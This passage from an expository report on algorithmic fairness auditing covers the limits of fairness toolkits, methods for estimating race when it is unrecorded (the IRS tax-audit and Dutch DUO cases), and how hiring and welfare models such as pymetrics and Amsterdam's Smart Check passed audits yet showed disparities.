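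A score can also change what staff think their job is. Judges sentence people for several reasons, including punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation, but a reoffending score estimates only the danger a person poses. Selbst and colleagues warn that judges may come to give the most weight to the purpose that has a score. An auditor would have to compare decisions made before and after the tool was introduced to see whether this had happened.

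### Harms with no column in the table

A toolkit would give the same result for two welfare offices that use the same model, select the same people and have identical confusion matrices, even if they treat those people differently. One office might send a letter asking for a missing payslip, while the other stops the claimant's payments, searches the home and allows no appeal.

Fairness toolkits fall into the formalism trap when they reduce discrimination law to a calculation. The law is largely about reasons and procedure, so whether a dismissal is legal can depend on why the employer made it. In US employment cases, the four-fifths calculation is only the first step. The employer can then argue that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the person who brought the case can argue that the employer refused an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative.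 A toolkit can do the first calculation but supplies little evidence for the later steps.

A low error rate also does not settle whether an office should score people at all. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) reports that some humanities scholars call for "ethical refusal", meaning that developers should consider not building certain systems. A toolkit needs a dataset or a model before it can calculate anything, so the decision to build a system has often been made before anyone opens the toolkit.

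The abstraction argument is persuasive about what measurements leave out, but it is conceptual and includes no estimate of how often each trap causes harm. Statistics can also fix some of these failures. In the hospital case, researchers found the disparity by measuring it, and changing the prediction target removed most of it.

### Do users understand the results?

Early researchers of toolkits mostly asked data scientists what they needed. In 2021, Lee and Singh compared six open-source toolkits with practitioners' needs. Practitioners' complaints included poor compatibility with other software and inadequate documentation, according to Thirunahari's summary, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*. A year later, Deng and colleagues watched practitioners think aloud as they learned to use AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, and again found unmet needs.

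A newer study, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested people without technical training using FairAware, a dashboard the researchers built with help from human resources staff. The dashboard shows how often a job-matching algorithm suggests vacancies to different groups. For each group, it displays four fairness measures and an overall score that combines them, using weights the user can change. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language fluency.

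The researchers recruited 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers online. Participants took a test on how the measures and the overall score work, spent about 17 minutes on three tasks, and took the test again. One task was to choose an attribute, such as age, and name the group that fared worst on it.

Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. The median test score rose only from 39.6% to 43.2%, and participants with better scores were no more likely to find the right group. Younger participants and those who spent longer on the tasks did better. Human resources employees did no better than job seekers.

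Participants' confidence that they understood the tool was a poor guide to whether they did. It had a correlation of 0.51 with their previous familiarity with fairness measures but only 0.26 with their final test scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. An organisation that lets its most confident employee interpret the dashboard may therefore not be choosing the person who understands it best.

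Specialists can misread the measures too. Verheyden and colleagues warn that people may think a high impact ratio means an algorithm is fair "when it actually indicates the opposite". But by the paper's own definition, a ratio close to 1 means a group does almost as well as the most favoured one, so those people would be right.

The 60% success rate is weak evidence of whether users could find a bias in practice. FairAware already displayed each group's scores in traffic-light colours, so participants only had to read the answer. They also had no reason to suspect the data, whereas the hospital's problem was the choice of target. But this was a single short session with nothing at stake, and people who used such a tool at work might improve. FairAware also withholds results for very small groups, which prevents users from reading too much into chance differences but leaves those groups unassessed.

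Even a tool that people understand may not change what they build. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) reviewed 37 publications and found that most evaluations tested usability and did little to test whether the tools changed AI development.

### The parts of an audit without tools

Measuring a model is only one part of an audit. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools, including software, checklists and guidebooks, and sorted them by the stage of the audit at which people use them. They also interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations.

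| Stage | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding harms and systems to audit | 45 | AI Incident Database |
| Setting standards | 194 | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Giving auditors access to models and data | 13 | Airbnb's Project Lighthouse |
| Collecting data independently | 43 | Mozilla's YouTube Regrets |
| Analysing performance | 126 | AI Fairness 360 |
| Communicating results | 2 | Google's Facets |
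| Advocacy and resistance | 14 | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub |

The paper's text gives slightly lower counts for most stages, and the total exceeds 390, presumably because some tools serve more than one stage. By either count, nearly three-quarters of the entries help people set standards or analyse performance. Few help an auditor get access, explain the findings to the public or press for a remedy.

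The number of tools does not measure how well they work, since one good incident database could be more useful than fifty statements of principle. The interviews are better evidence of a shortage. Practitioners struggled to get reliable data, and one auditor from a civil society group said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data". The same auditor wanted guidance on the parts of an audit unrelated to fairness. Despite the many standards available, practitioners also had no common method. *Who Audits the Auditors?* had found that 62% of 152 practitioners used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

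Ojewale and colleagues searched mainly in English and recruited interviewees largely through their own contacts, so their catalogue probably underrepresents tools from outside North America and Europe. They stopped adding tools in September 2023. A later presentation from the project, *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, covers more than 400 tools and still finds that they neglect communication, advocacy and the discovery of harms.

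### How far better tools would help

Toolkit makers can fairly say that they never promised a complete audit. IBM's guidance for AI Fairness 360 limits it to problems such as allocation and risk assessment, where the protected attributes are clear, and presents its results as the start of a wider discussion. Fairlearn's user guide explains the abstraction traps. A company that presents a toolkit's output as proof of fairness claims more than its makers do, but a warning in the documentation does little to inform a manager who sees only the final score.

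Measurement also remains necessary. The disparity in the hospital programme wasn't visible in individual patients and appeared only when researchers compared thousands of people with similar scores. A toolkit could have made a similar comparison if someone had given it illness as the label.

Newer tools are meant to help people decide what to test. *Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) describes an assistant for software testers that combines a language model with a library of fairness research. A tester describes a system in ordinary language, and the assistant suggests possible sources of bias and gaps in the test plan. For a sign language translator, it suggested testing regional dialects and pointed out that the plan included no older signers. Such suggestions can identify people missing from the tests, which a table of error rates cannot do. But Johnson and colleagues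 tried the assistant only on example tasks, without testers, so it is unknown whether it would help people find more faults or just give them longer lists to check.

Guidance of this kind could have prompted a developer to ask whether cost was a good measure of need, but it could not have supplied the health records needed to answer. Most of the other blind spots also call for evidence that guidance can't supply. An auditor needs staff's final decisions to learn what they do with a score, and has to read case files and talk to people who were investigated to learn how an investigation affects them. Toolkits are therefore a reasonable way to do the calculations in an audit but a poor basis for deciding what it should cover. The manufacturer of the health algorithm had the data to compare illness at equal scores across 3.7 million patients, and it did so after outside researchers had shown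 it what to look for.

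## How can an audit test for racial bias when race is not recorded?

The hospital researchers could compare Black and white patients because the hospital had recorded race, but many organisations do not record it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, does not ask taxpayers their race, and US law generally forbids lenders from asking about it, except for mortgages and in a few other cases. Every group measure, from the impact ratio to the false positive rate, requires data on who belongs to which group. Disparities can still exist when race is not recorded, but they are harder to find.

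### Asking people

The simplest solution is to ask people their race. Self-reported race reflects how people see themselves, but some decline to answer, and the audit's result can depend on who declines.

Suppose an employer selects 30 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. If a random half of the applicants state their race, the ratio will probably stay near 0.75, though the smaller sample makes it less certain. But suppose the employer asks after making its decisions, and all the selected applicants answer but only half of the rejected ones do. The auditor then sees 30 of 65 Black applicants and 40 of 70 white applicants selected. The ratio is now 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule, even though both groups responded in the same way. Asking before the decision reduces this problem, but applicants who fear discrimination may still decline to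 answer.

### Inferring race from name and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the probability that a person belongs to a racial group from their surname and neighbourhood. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used a version that adds the first name:

P(Black | F, S, G) = P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(G | Black) × P(Black) / (the same product for Black people + the same product for everyone else)

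F is the first name, S the surname and G the neighbourhood. The original method leaves out F. Only the ratio of the two products matters, so the calculation can start with the odds in the whole population and multiply them by one ratio at a time. The numbers below are invented.

| Evidence | Times as common among Black people as among others | Odds of being Black | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
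| None | – | 0.12 / 0.88 = 0.136 | 12% |
| Surname | 4 | 0.545 | 35% |
| Neighbourhood | 4 | 2.18 | 69% |
| First name | 2 | 4.36 | 81% |

Multiplying the ratios assumes that names and neighbourhood are independent within each racial group. If Black people with this surname rarely live in this neighbourhood, 81% is too high. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the assumption is probably false, so they checked their estimates against the race North Carolina voters gave when registering. The estimates were reasonably accurate overall, though they may have been too low for people claiming a tax credit for low earners. The method also leaves many people's race uncertain. It gave only 4.4% of taxpayers a probability of at least 90% of being Black, although about 12% of the population is Black.

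### How wrong guesses distort a gap

Elzayn and colleagues used the probabilities as weights, so the person in the example would count as 0.81 of a Black taxpayer and 0.19 of a non-Black one. Weighting keeps the uncertainty that would be lost by treating everyone with a probability above 50% as Black, but it can still give a wrong estimate of the gap between the two groups.

Suppose a tax office audits people in two areas with 1,000 taxpayers each. (A tax audit is an official check of someone's tax return, not an audit of an algorithm.)

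| Share audited | Area that is 80% Black | Area that is 20% Black |
|---|---|---|
| Black taxpayers | 13% | 10% |
| Other taxpayers | 8% | 5% |
| Everyone | 12% | 6% |

The true audit rates are 12.4% for Black taxpayers and 5.6% for others, a gap of 6.8 percentage points. A researcher who knows only the area sees only the bottom row. Weighting by probability gives 10.8% and 7.2%, a gap of 3.6 points, because it counts some audits of Black taxpayers toward the other group and vice versa.

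The researcher could instead draw a straight line through the audit rates of the two areas. The rate rises by 6 points as the probability of being Black rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so it would rise by 10 points from 0 to 1. This estimate overstates the racial gap, because living in the first area adds 3 points to everyone's audit rate and those points are included in the estimate.

Elzayn and colleagues proved when the truth lies between the two estimates. If Y records whether a person was audited, B whether they are Black, and b their estimated probability of being Black, then in a large sample:

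weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

straight-line estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if Black people face more audits than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the straight-line estimate is too high. The formulas also require accurate probabilities.

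An auditor needs some real data on race to check these conditions. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to the North Carolina voter records and found that both covariances were positive, with similar results in six other states. Without such a sample, an auditor would not know whether the true value lay between the two estimates.

### Who the IRS audited, and why

The main analysis covered about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. Across the two estimates, it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

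Most of the disparity was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim it, but that explained only about a fifth of the overall gap in the researchers' main breakdown. Among claimants, Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants.

To find the cause, the researchers needed to know who had underpaid, but ordinary audits show this only for the people the IRS selects. They used 71,878 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which the IRS conducts for research. Among the EITC claimants in this sample, they simulated different rules for choosing whom to audit, while keeping the number of audits the same.

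| How EITC returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted underpayments of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The main IRS selection program looked for wrongly claimed credits. Wrong claims often involve a child who does not meet the rules on residence or family relationship, an error that was more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who had hidden business income, and these people were disproportionately not Black. As with the health algorithm, the choice of target caused much of the disparity, although the system did not use race.

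The target explained only part of the gap. Even if the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed the most, it would have audited 2.31% of Black claimants and 1.23% of others, a smaller gap than the real one. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the IRS lacked Social Security numbers for many parents, especially Black and Hispanic fathers, which made it harder to confirm their children's eligibility.

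Changing the target would detect more unpaid tax, but the IRS might have to audit fewer people. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the agency about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns.

Werfel (2023), then the IRS commissioner, told Congress in September that internal work had validated the study's general findings. The agency promised to conduct far fewer postal audits of the EITC and similar credits and to change how it selected cases. In an earlier letter, Werfel had said that the IRS would use inferred race only to analyse past audits, never to choose whom to audit. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's tax inspectorate, confirmed that EITC audits had fallen significantly and that the IRS was developing two new selection models. But the IRS had set no measurable goal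 for reducing the racial disparity. Fewer audits benefit claimants of every race, so the decline does not show that selection has become fairer.

### Getting totals from a statistics office

In some countries, a statistics office already holds the missing information. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents, and it investigated students it suspected of lying about their address. A profile gave each student a risk score based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Staff then chose which of the scored students to check, often with a home visit.

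Early evidence of bias relied on surnames and assessments, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). DUO then had the non-profit Algorithm Audit examine the process using data from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office. The office knew where students and their parents were born but shared only totals for groups of more than ten people. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) covers more than 300,000 grant recipients.

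In 2014, 22% of recipients had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. They made up 63% of the 2,810 students whom staff selected for a check. Compared with students of Dutch origin:

- the profile rated them high-risk 2.0 times as often
- staff selected them for a check 6.2 times as often
- they were 3.0 times as likely to receive a home visit that found no misuse.

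Students in lower vocational education and those living near their parents got higher scores, and both groups included a large share of students with a non-European background. Age had a slight opposite effect, because younger students got higher scores and students with a non-European background were older on average.

Staff selection then widened the gap. Even among students the profile rated high-risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual officials and suggested that work instructions, such as one excluding student houses from visits, may have contributed.

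The difference between 6.2 and 3.0 suggests that checks on students with a non-European background found misuse more often. This does not prove these students broke the rules more often, because the investigations may have been biased and the random samples were too small to compare the groups.

The totals also show that one figure for the profile is not enough. In 2019, staff selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin, although the profile rated them high-risk only 0.9 times as often, which looks fair on its own. Many students born outside Europe were in an "unknown" risk category because DUO had no address for their parents, and the children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented among high-risk students.

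Because the data covered every recipient on a given date, these comparisons have no sampling error. However, they can't show whether the grandchildren of migrants were treated differently, because the statistics office counts them as Dutch. An auditor also has to decide in advance which totals to request, and Algorithm Audit asked for figures on 1,401 groups.

The Dutch privacy regulator found that DUO had based its risk factors on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, according to DataGuidance. The government had apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, before the new figures arrived. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* (2024) reported calls for compensation the next month. That November, the government said it would set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

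### Calculating bounds

An auditor who cannot fill in missing demographic data can still calculate how much that data could change the result. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues did this in *Auditing the Audits* for 116 hiring-tool audits that companies had published under a New York City law. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants.

Suppose a tool assessed a_app applicants known to belong to group a and selected a_sel of them, and that x other applicants have no recorded group. If all x belonged to group a, its selection rate SR_a would lie between these limits:

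a_sel / (a_app + x) ≤ SR_a ≤ (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the missing applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants recorded as Black, the most selected group had a rate of 50%, and another 50 applicants did not state their race. The reported ratio is 0.90. If all 50 were Black and none were selected, the rate for Black applicants would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 50 were Black and all were selected, the ratio would be 1.27. The four-fifths rule requires a ratio of at least 0.80, so the audit does not establish whether the tool passes.

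Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 on this calculation. This is a worst case, because it places every missing applicant in one group and assumes the tool rejected them all. It repeats the assumption for each group in turn, although the same 50 people cannot all be Black and all be Asian.

The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. In the example, if Black people made up a fifth of the known applicants, they would account for 10 of the missing 50, and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.82. But people who withhold their race may differ from those who state it, and the researchers thought an identical mix unlikely. Neither percentage estimates how many tools actually fall below 0.8.

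Companies could narrow the bounds without learning anyone's race, because they know whether the tool selected each applicant. If it selected 25 of the 50 applicants whose race is missing, at most 25 of those it rejected could be Black. The lowest possible selection rate for Black applicants would then be 45/125, or 36%, and the ratio would be 0.72 instead of 0.60.

### What to report when data are missing

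*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested whether missing data change which mitigation an audit recommends. The experiment used US census survey data and five options, including reweighing, separate thresholds and no mitigation. Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels, and in some runs the hidden labels were mostly those of smaller groups.

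Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. But rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed, and therefore a different sample of records, changed it in 54%. Reporting only the first figure would make missing labels look more disruptive than an ordinary rerun.

Tomar hid the labels only from the mitigation methods and always used the complete set to measure the results, which an organisation with missing data cannot do. The findings therefore do not mean that auditors can manage without the labels.

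Tomar recommends that audit reports list the options considered, the rule for choosing among them, and any options that produce identical predictions. Reports would also state how much the result varies between reruns, how many labels are missing, and whether labels are missing more often for some groups. Finally, they would give the gaps between combined groups such as Black women, identify the worst-served group, and report the accuracy for that group. An auditor with incomplete data could estimate these last three items only for people whose group is known.

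### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits most uses of "special category" data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Exceptions include uses with explicit consent and uses for official statistics. The rule also applies to inferred information. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data such as a spouse's name can be special category data if they indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic.

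Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, use special category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, record why it needs the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

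This wording gives little help to an agency that buys a system or to an outside auditor who needs the provider's data. It probably would not have covered DUO's profile either, because the act is not meant to apply to systems that only follow rules written by people. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a that would also cover organisations using AI systems, and systems that are not high-risk. Anyone planning an audit should check the act's current consolidated text before relying on the 2024 wording.

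Privacy advocates can object that a file of people's ethnicity is dangerous, however good the reason for creating it. Someone could steal it, or a later government could use it against the people listed. Inferring ethnicity also labels people without asking them, and the labels are sometimes wrong.

But the lack of such a file did not protect Black taxpayers or Dutch students from unequal treatment, and researchers could measure that treatment without giving people's race or origin to the officials who selected them. Statistics Netherlands released only totals, and Treasury economists handled the identifiable tax records before giving anonymised results to the other researchers. This argument is persuasive where a trusted institution can keep the data separate, but weaker for a private employer that would have to collect and guard the data itself.

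## Can a system pass its audit and still treat people unfairly?

Even when an auditor knows everyone's race or nationality, a reassuring result may not hold for the people the system is later used on. An audit covers particular models, people and dates, and the system may behave differently outside them. Researchers and journalists have shown how this happens with the online games pymetrics sells for screening job applicants and with Smart Check, Amsterdam's model for selecting welfare applications to investigate.

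### From games to a recommendation

Employers sent applicants to the pymetrics website to play 12 or 16 short games. The games were meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning ability, and nobody could win or lose them. The software recorded how each person played and reused the results if the person applied within 330 days for another job that used pymetrics.

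The company trained a separate model for each client. At least 50 of the client's current employees, usually its high performers, played the games, and the model learned what distinguished them from other people in the pymetrics database. It then scored applicants from 0 to 1 by how closely they resembled those employees. In the company's usual analysis, a score above 0.5 meant "recommend". The software did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and a recruiter was unlikely to look at these because the average position attracted about 2,400 applications.

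A model like this can easily favour the groups that already hold the jobs. To prevent that, pymetrics tested each model before release on what it called a bias group. This was typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic group. The lowest impact ratio had to be at least 0.8. If a model failed, the company looked for a different combination of game features, and if none passed, it abandoned the model. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said it "proactively" removed bias from every algorithm.

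### The audit that pymetrics passed

In 2020, pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to check this claim. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit. To guard against pressure from their client, the auditors had the full payment made to the university as a grant before they delivered their findings. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they planned, and they kept the right to publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, but it states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

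The auditors received the source code and the working files for seven completed models, but the underlying data for only one. They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tested the system with employee data they had invented to produce a biased model. Each time, the software either blocked the model or found a version that passed.

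The pymetrics software did not stop a data scientist from releasing an untested model, but staff had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed. The auditors considered this reasonable protection. They also found that some groups had more gaps in their game data than others, and that pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players. When the auditors filled the gaps by other methods, the model still met the four-fifths rule at the cut-offs pymetrics used.

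*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' report to the company, concludes that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to a list of qualifications. The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine models customised for particular clients, the company's annual re-tests of its models on real applicants, or whether the games predicted job performance.

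That last omission matters most, because a model can pass on the bias group and fail on the people who apply. Suppose a model recommends 50% of Black players and 55% of white players in the bias group, a ratio of 0.91. The employer then advertises the job in places where the white readers resemble its staff more than the Black readers do. Among the actual applicants, the same model recommends 40% of Black people and 56% of white people, a ratio of 0.71. Wilson and colleagues warned that the bias group might not represent the applicants for a given job, and they expected the re-tests to catch any difference.

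*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the audit as an example of accountable AI "done well". The auditors were unusually open in documenting their methods and limits. But they established only that pymetrics ran the test it said it ran, not that its software treated applicants equally.

### The same software, one position at a time

For the study published in May 2026, Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The pooled selection rates, 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, pass the four-fifths rule, as did the rates in an earlier analysis by researchers at pymetrics.

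Pooling can hide large disparities. In HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, gives the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The numbers below are invented, with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants for each job.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
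|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70% | 50% | 0.71 for white applicants |
| Finance | 35% | 55% | 0.64 for Black applicants |
| Both together | 52.5% | 52.5% | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the combined figures show equal selection rates across groups. The higher selection rate for Black warehouse applicants does not help a Black applicant whom the software rejects for the finance job.

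Bana says the real pattern was roughly like this. However, the study found adverse impact on white applicants at only four positions, so large gaps in opposite directions must have been rare. More likely, many positions with small gaps diluted a few with large ones. Suppose nine jobs each recommend 55% of Black and 58% of white applicants, and a tenth recommends 30% and 60%. If every job attracts the same number of people from each group, the pooled rates are 52.5% and 58.2%, almost exactly the real ones. The pooled ratio is 0.90, even though the ratio at the tenth job is 0.50.

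Of the 1,746 positions, 772 had enough applicants of known race for the researchers to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. They found it at 136 positions, or 17.6%. Some of these results would be due to chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. That left 82 positions, or 10.6%, with only about four expected to be false alarms.

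These 82 positions received nearly 40,000 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all applications from that group. The share is higher than 10.6% partly because some positions attract far more people than others. Gaps are also easier to confirm statistically when a position has many applicants, so some positions with fewer applicants may have had similar gaps that the test could not confirm. If the software had recommended Black applicants for the 82 positions as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the researchers found adverse impact at 5.3% of positions, which received 14.7% of that group's applications.

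Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of the problem. In computing and mathematics, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although one in six positions showed adverse impact after the correction. The average for Black applicants fell below the threshold only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 across just eight positions.

The researchers also tested the combined race and sex groups that the 2021 audit had excluded. They found that 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. This suggests that the exclusion mattered, although the figure is not directly comparable with the 25.9% for all Black applicants. Dividing people by both race and sex creates more groups, and the highest selection rate among many groups tends to be higher by chance alone.

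The gaps do not show that the software rejected better candidates, because neither study tested whether people who did well in the games did well at work. Bommasani and colleagues also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that served the employer equally well. Even so, the gaps at individual positions could have prompted an investigation, which the pooled figures would not have done.

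### Rejected from every job

Suppose two employers each reject 40 of the same 100 applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, they will both reject about 16 of the same people. If they use the same model, they will both reject the same 40. An audit of either employer would give the same results in both cases, because it counts how many people that employer rejects and doesn't check whether the other employer rejected them too.

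Bommasani and colleagues could follow individuals across positions because pymetrics gave each applicant an identification number. About 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, received no recommendation. The result for four positions is much stronger evidence because it is based on more than 35,000 applicants.

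Sometimes the cause was a shared model. Different companies shared 42 of the models, so a person who applied to two companies that used the same one could get the same score from both, but few applicants did this. More often, different models gave similar scores to the same stored game results.

It is harder to show that relying on one vendor causes the problem. The researchers compared their data with a study in which Kline and colleagues sent some 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that study, rejections from several employers were about as common as they would be if each employer had decided independently. The researchers conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised screening. But Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. A weak candidate might fail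 at ten employers that used ten unrelated tests. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of centralised screening from that of differences in ability.

People who find a job stop applying, so those who apply many times may be unusually unsuccessful. In a simulation that avoids this problem, the researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, obtaining results for 939 people. Even the least successful person would have got 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers then considered only models for jobs that each person might plausibly have wanted, judging by where people with overlapping applications had applied. An applicant would have needed to try 25 of these models to reduce the chance of being rejected by all of them to below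 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

This harm can affect anyone, so comparing protected groups would not reveal it. A regulator would need records that link one person's applications across employers, which a vendor has but an individual employer does not.

Both sets of findings have limits. Only 40% of applicants stated their race. The researchers believe they undercounted the positions with adverse impact, because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. That is plausible, but whether they undercounted also depends on who withheld their race. The applicants came from many countries, so the US law whose standard the researchers used may not cover some positions. The researchers did not know what employers did with each recommendation. The data end in 2022, and Bommasani and colleagues note that vendors are now building hiring tools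 with language models and agents, which may behave differently from a model trained on games.

### Amsterdam corrects its model

The 2021 audit of pymetrics used a reference group instead of real applicants. Amsterdam tested Smart Check on real welfare applications before using it, but the results still did not last.

The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find faults in a larger share of the applications it did investigate, and avoid bias. Its model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution from each of 15 characteristics and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a person's score. The city judged fairness by comparing false positive shares between groups, so that needless investigations would fall evenly on each group.

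Before launch, the city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which, as Pulitzer Center notes, organisations rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

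The city then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had been worth investigating and more to those whose applications had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. In testing, the retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city's internal tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

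After the correction, the gap between men and women remained and the gap between parents and people without children grew, according to Lighthouse Reports. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. But the model had passed the city's main test. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, says the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

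### The live pilot

In a 2023 pilot, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while the Algorithm Register lists it as April to July.

| Comparison | First model, tested before launch | Corrected model, tested before launch | Corrected model, live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Nearly equal | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often |
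| Sex | Men wrongly flagged more often | Men still wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged 22% more often |

The number of investigations rose, although the city had built the model to reduce it. Investigators were about as likely as before to find a problem in the applications they checked, so the model had not improved targeting.

A pilot of this size cannot measure the disparities precisely. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The significance test used for hiring would give a z of 1.4, well within the range of chance. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, z would be 2.1, just outside that range. The 22% figure is therefore a warning that the model might disadvantage women, but a poor estimate of how much it would have done so over several years.

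### What went wrong?

The training data partly explains this. More than half of the cases in it were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate the risk among ordinary applicants.

The size of the error can be sketched with odds. If half of the training cases are positive and the scores are accurate for those cases, a score of 0.56, the city's threshold, means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of new cases are positive and nothing else differs, the odds have to be multiplied by 7 / 93:

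1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%

An application that barely reached the threshold would then have a 9% chance of being faulty, not 56%. The real mismatch was probably smaller, because caseworkers may miss some faulty applications, which would put the true share above 7%. Still, the calculation supports Lighthouse Reports' view that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have reduced investigations by raising it.

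The model may also have learned caseworkers' biases from its subjective labels. But none of this explains why the disparities reversed. The test before launch used the same kind of training data and labels, so those faults were already present when the corrected model appeared fair. Several explanations are possible, but nobody has established which is right:

- The city may have adjusted the weights to suit the applications in its test, in which case some of the equality would disappear with any new set of people.
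- The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021 and 2022.
- Investigators handling live cases may have judged applications differently from the experts who re-examined old ones.
- Some of the change may have been chance.

The correction for nationality could also have affected women indirectly, because changing the weights on some records changes how the model treats everyone. It had already made results worse for parents, but that does not show that it caused the reversal between men and women.

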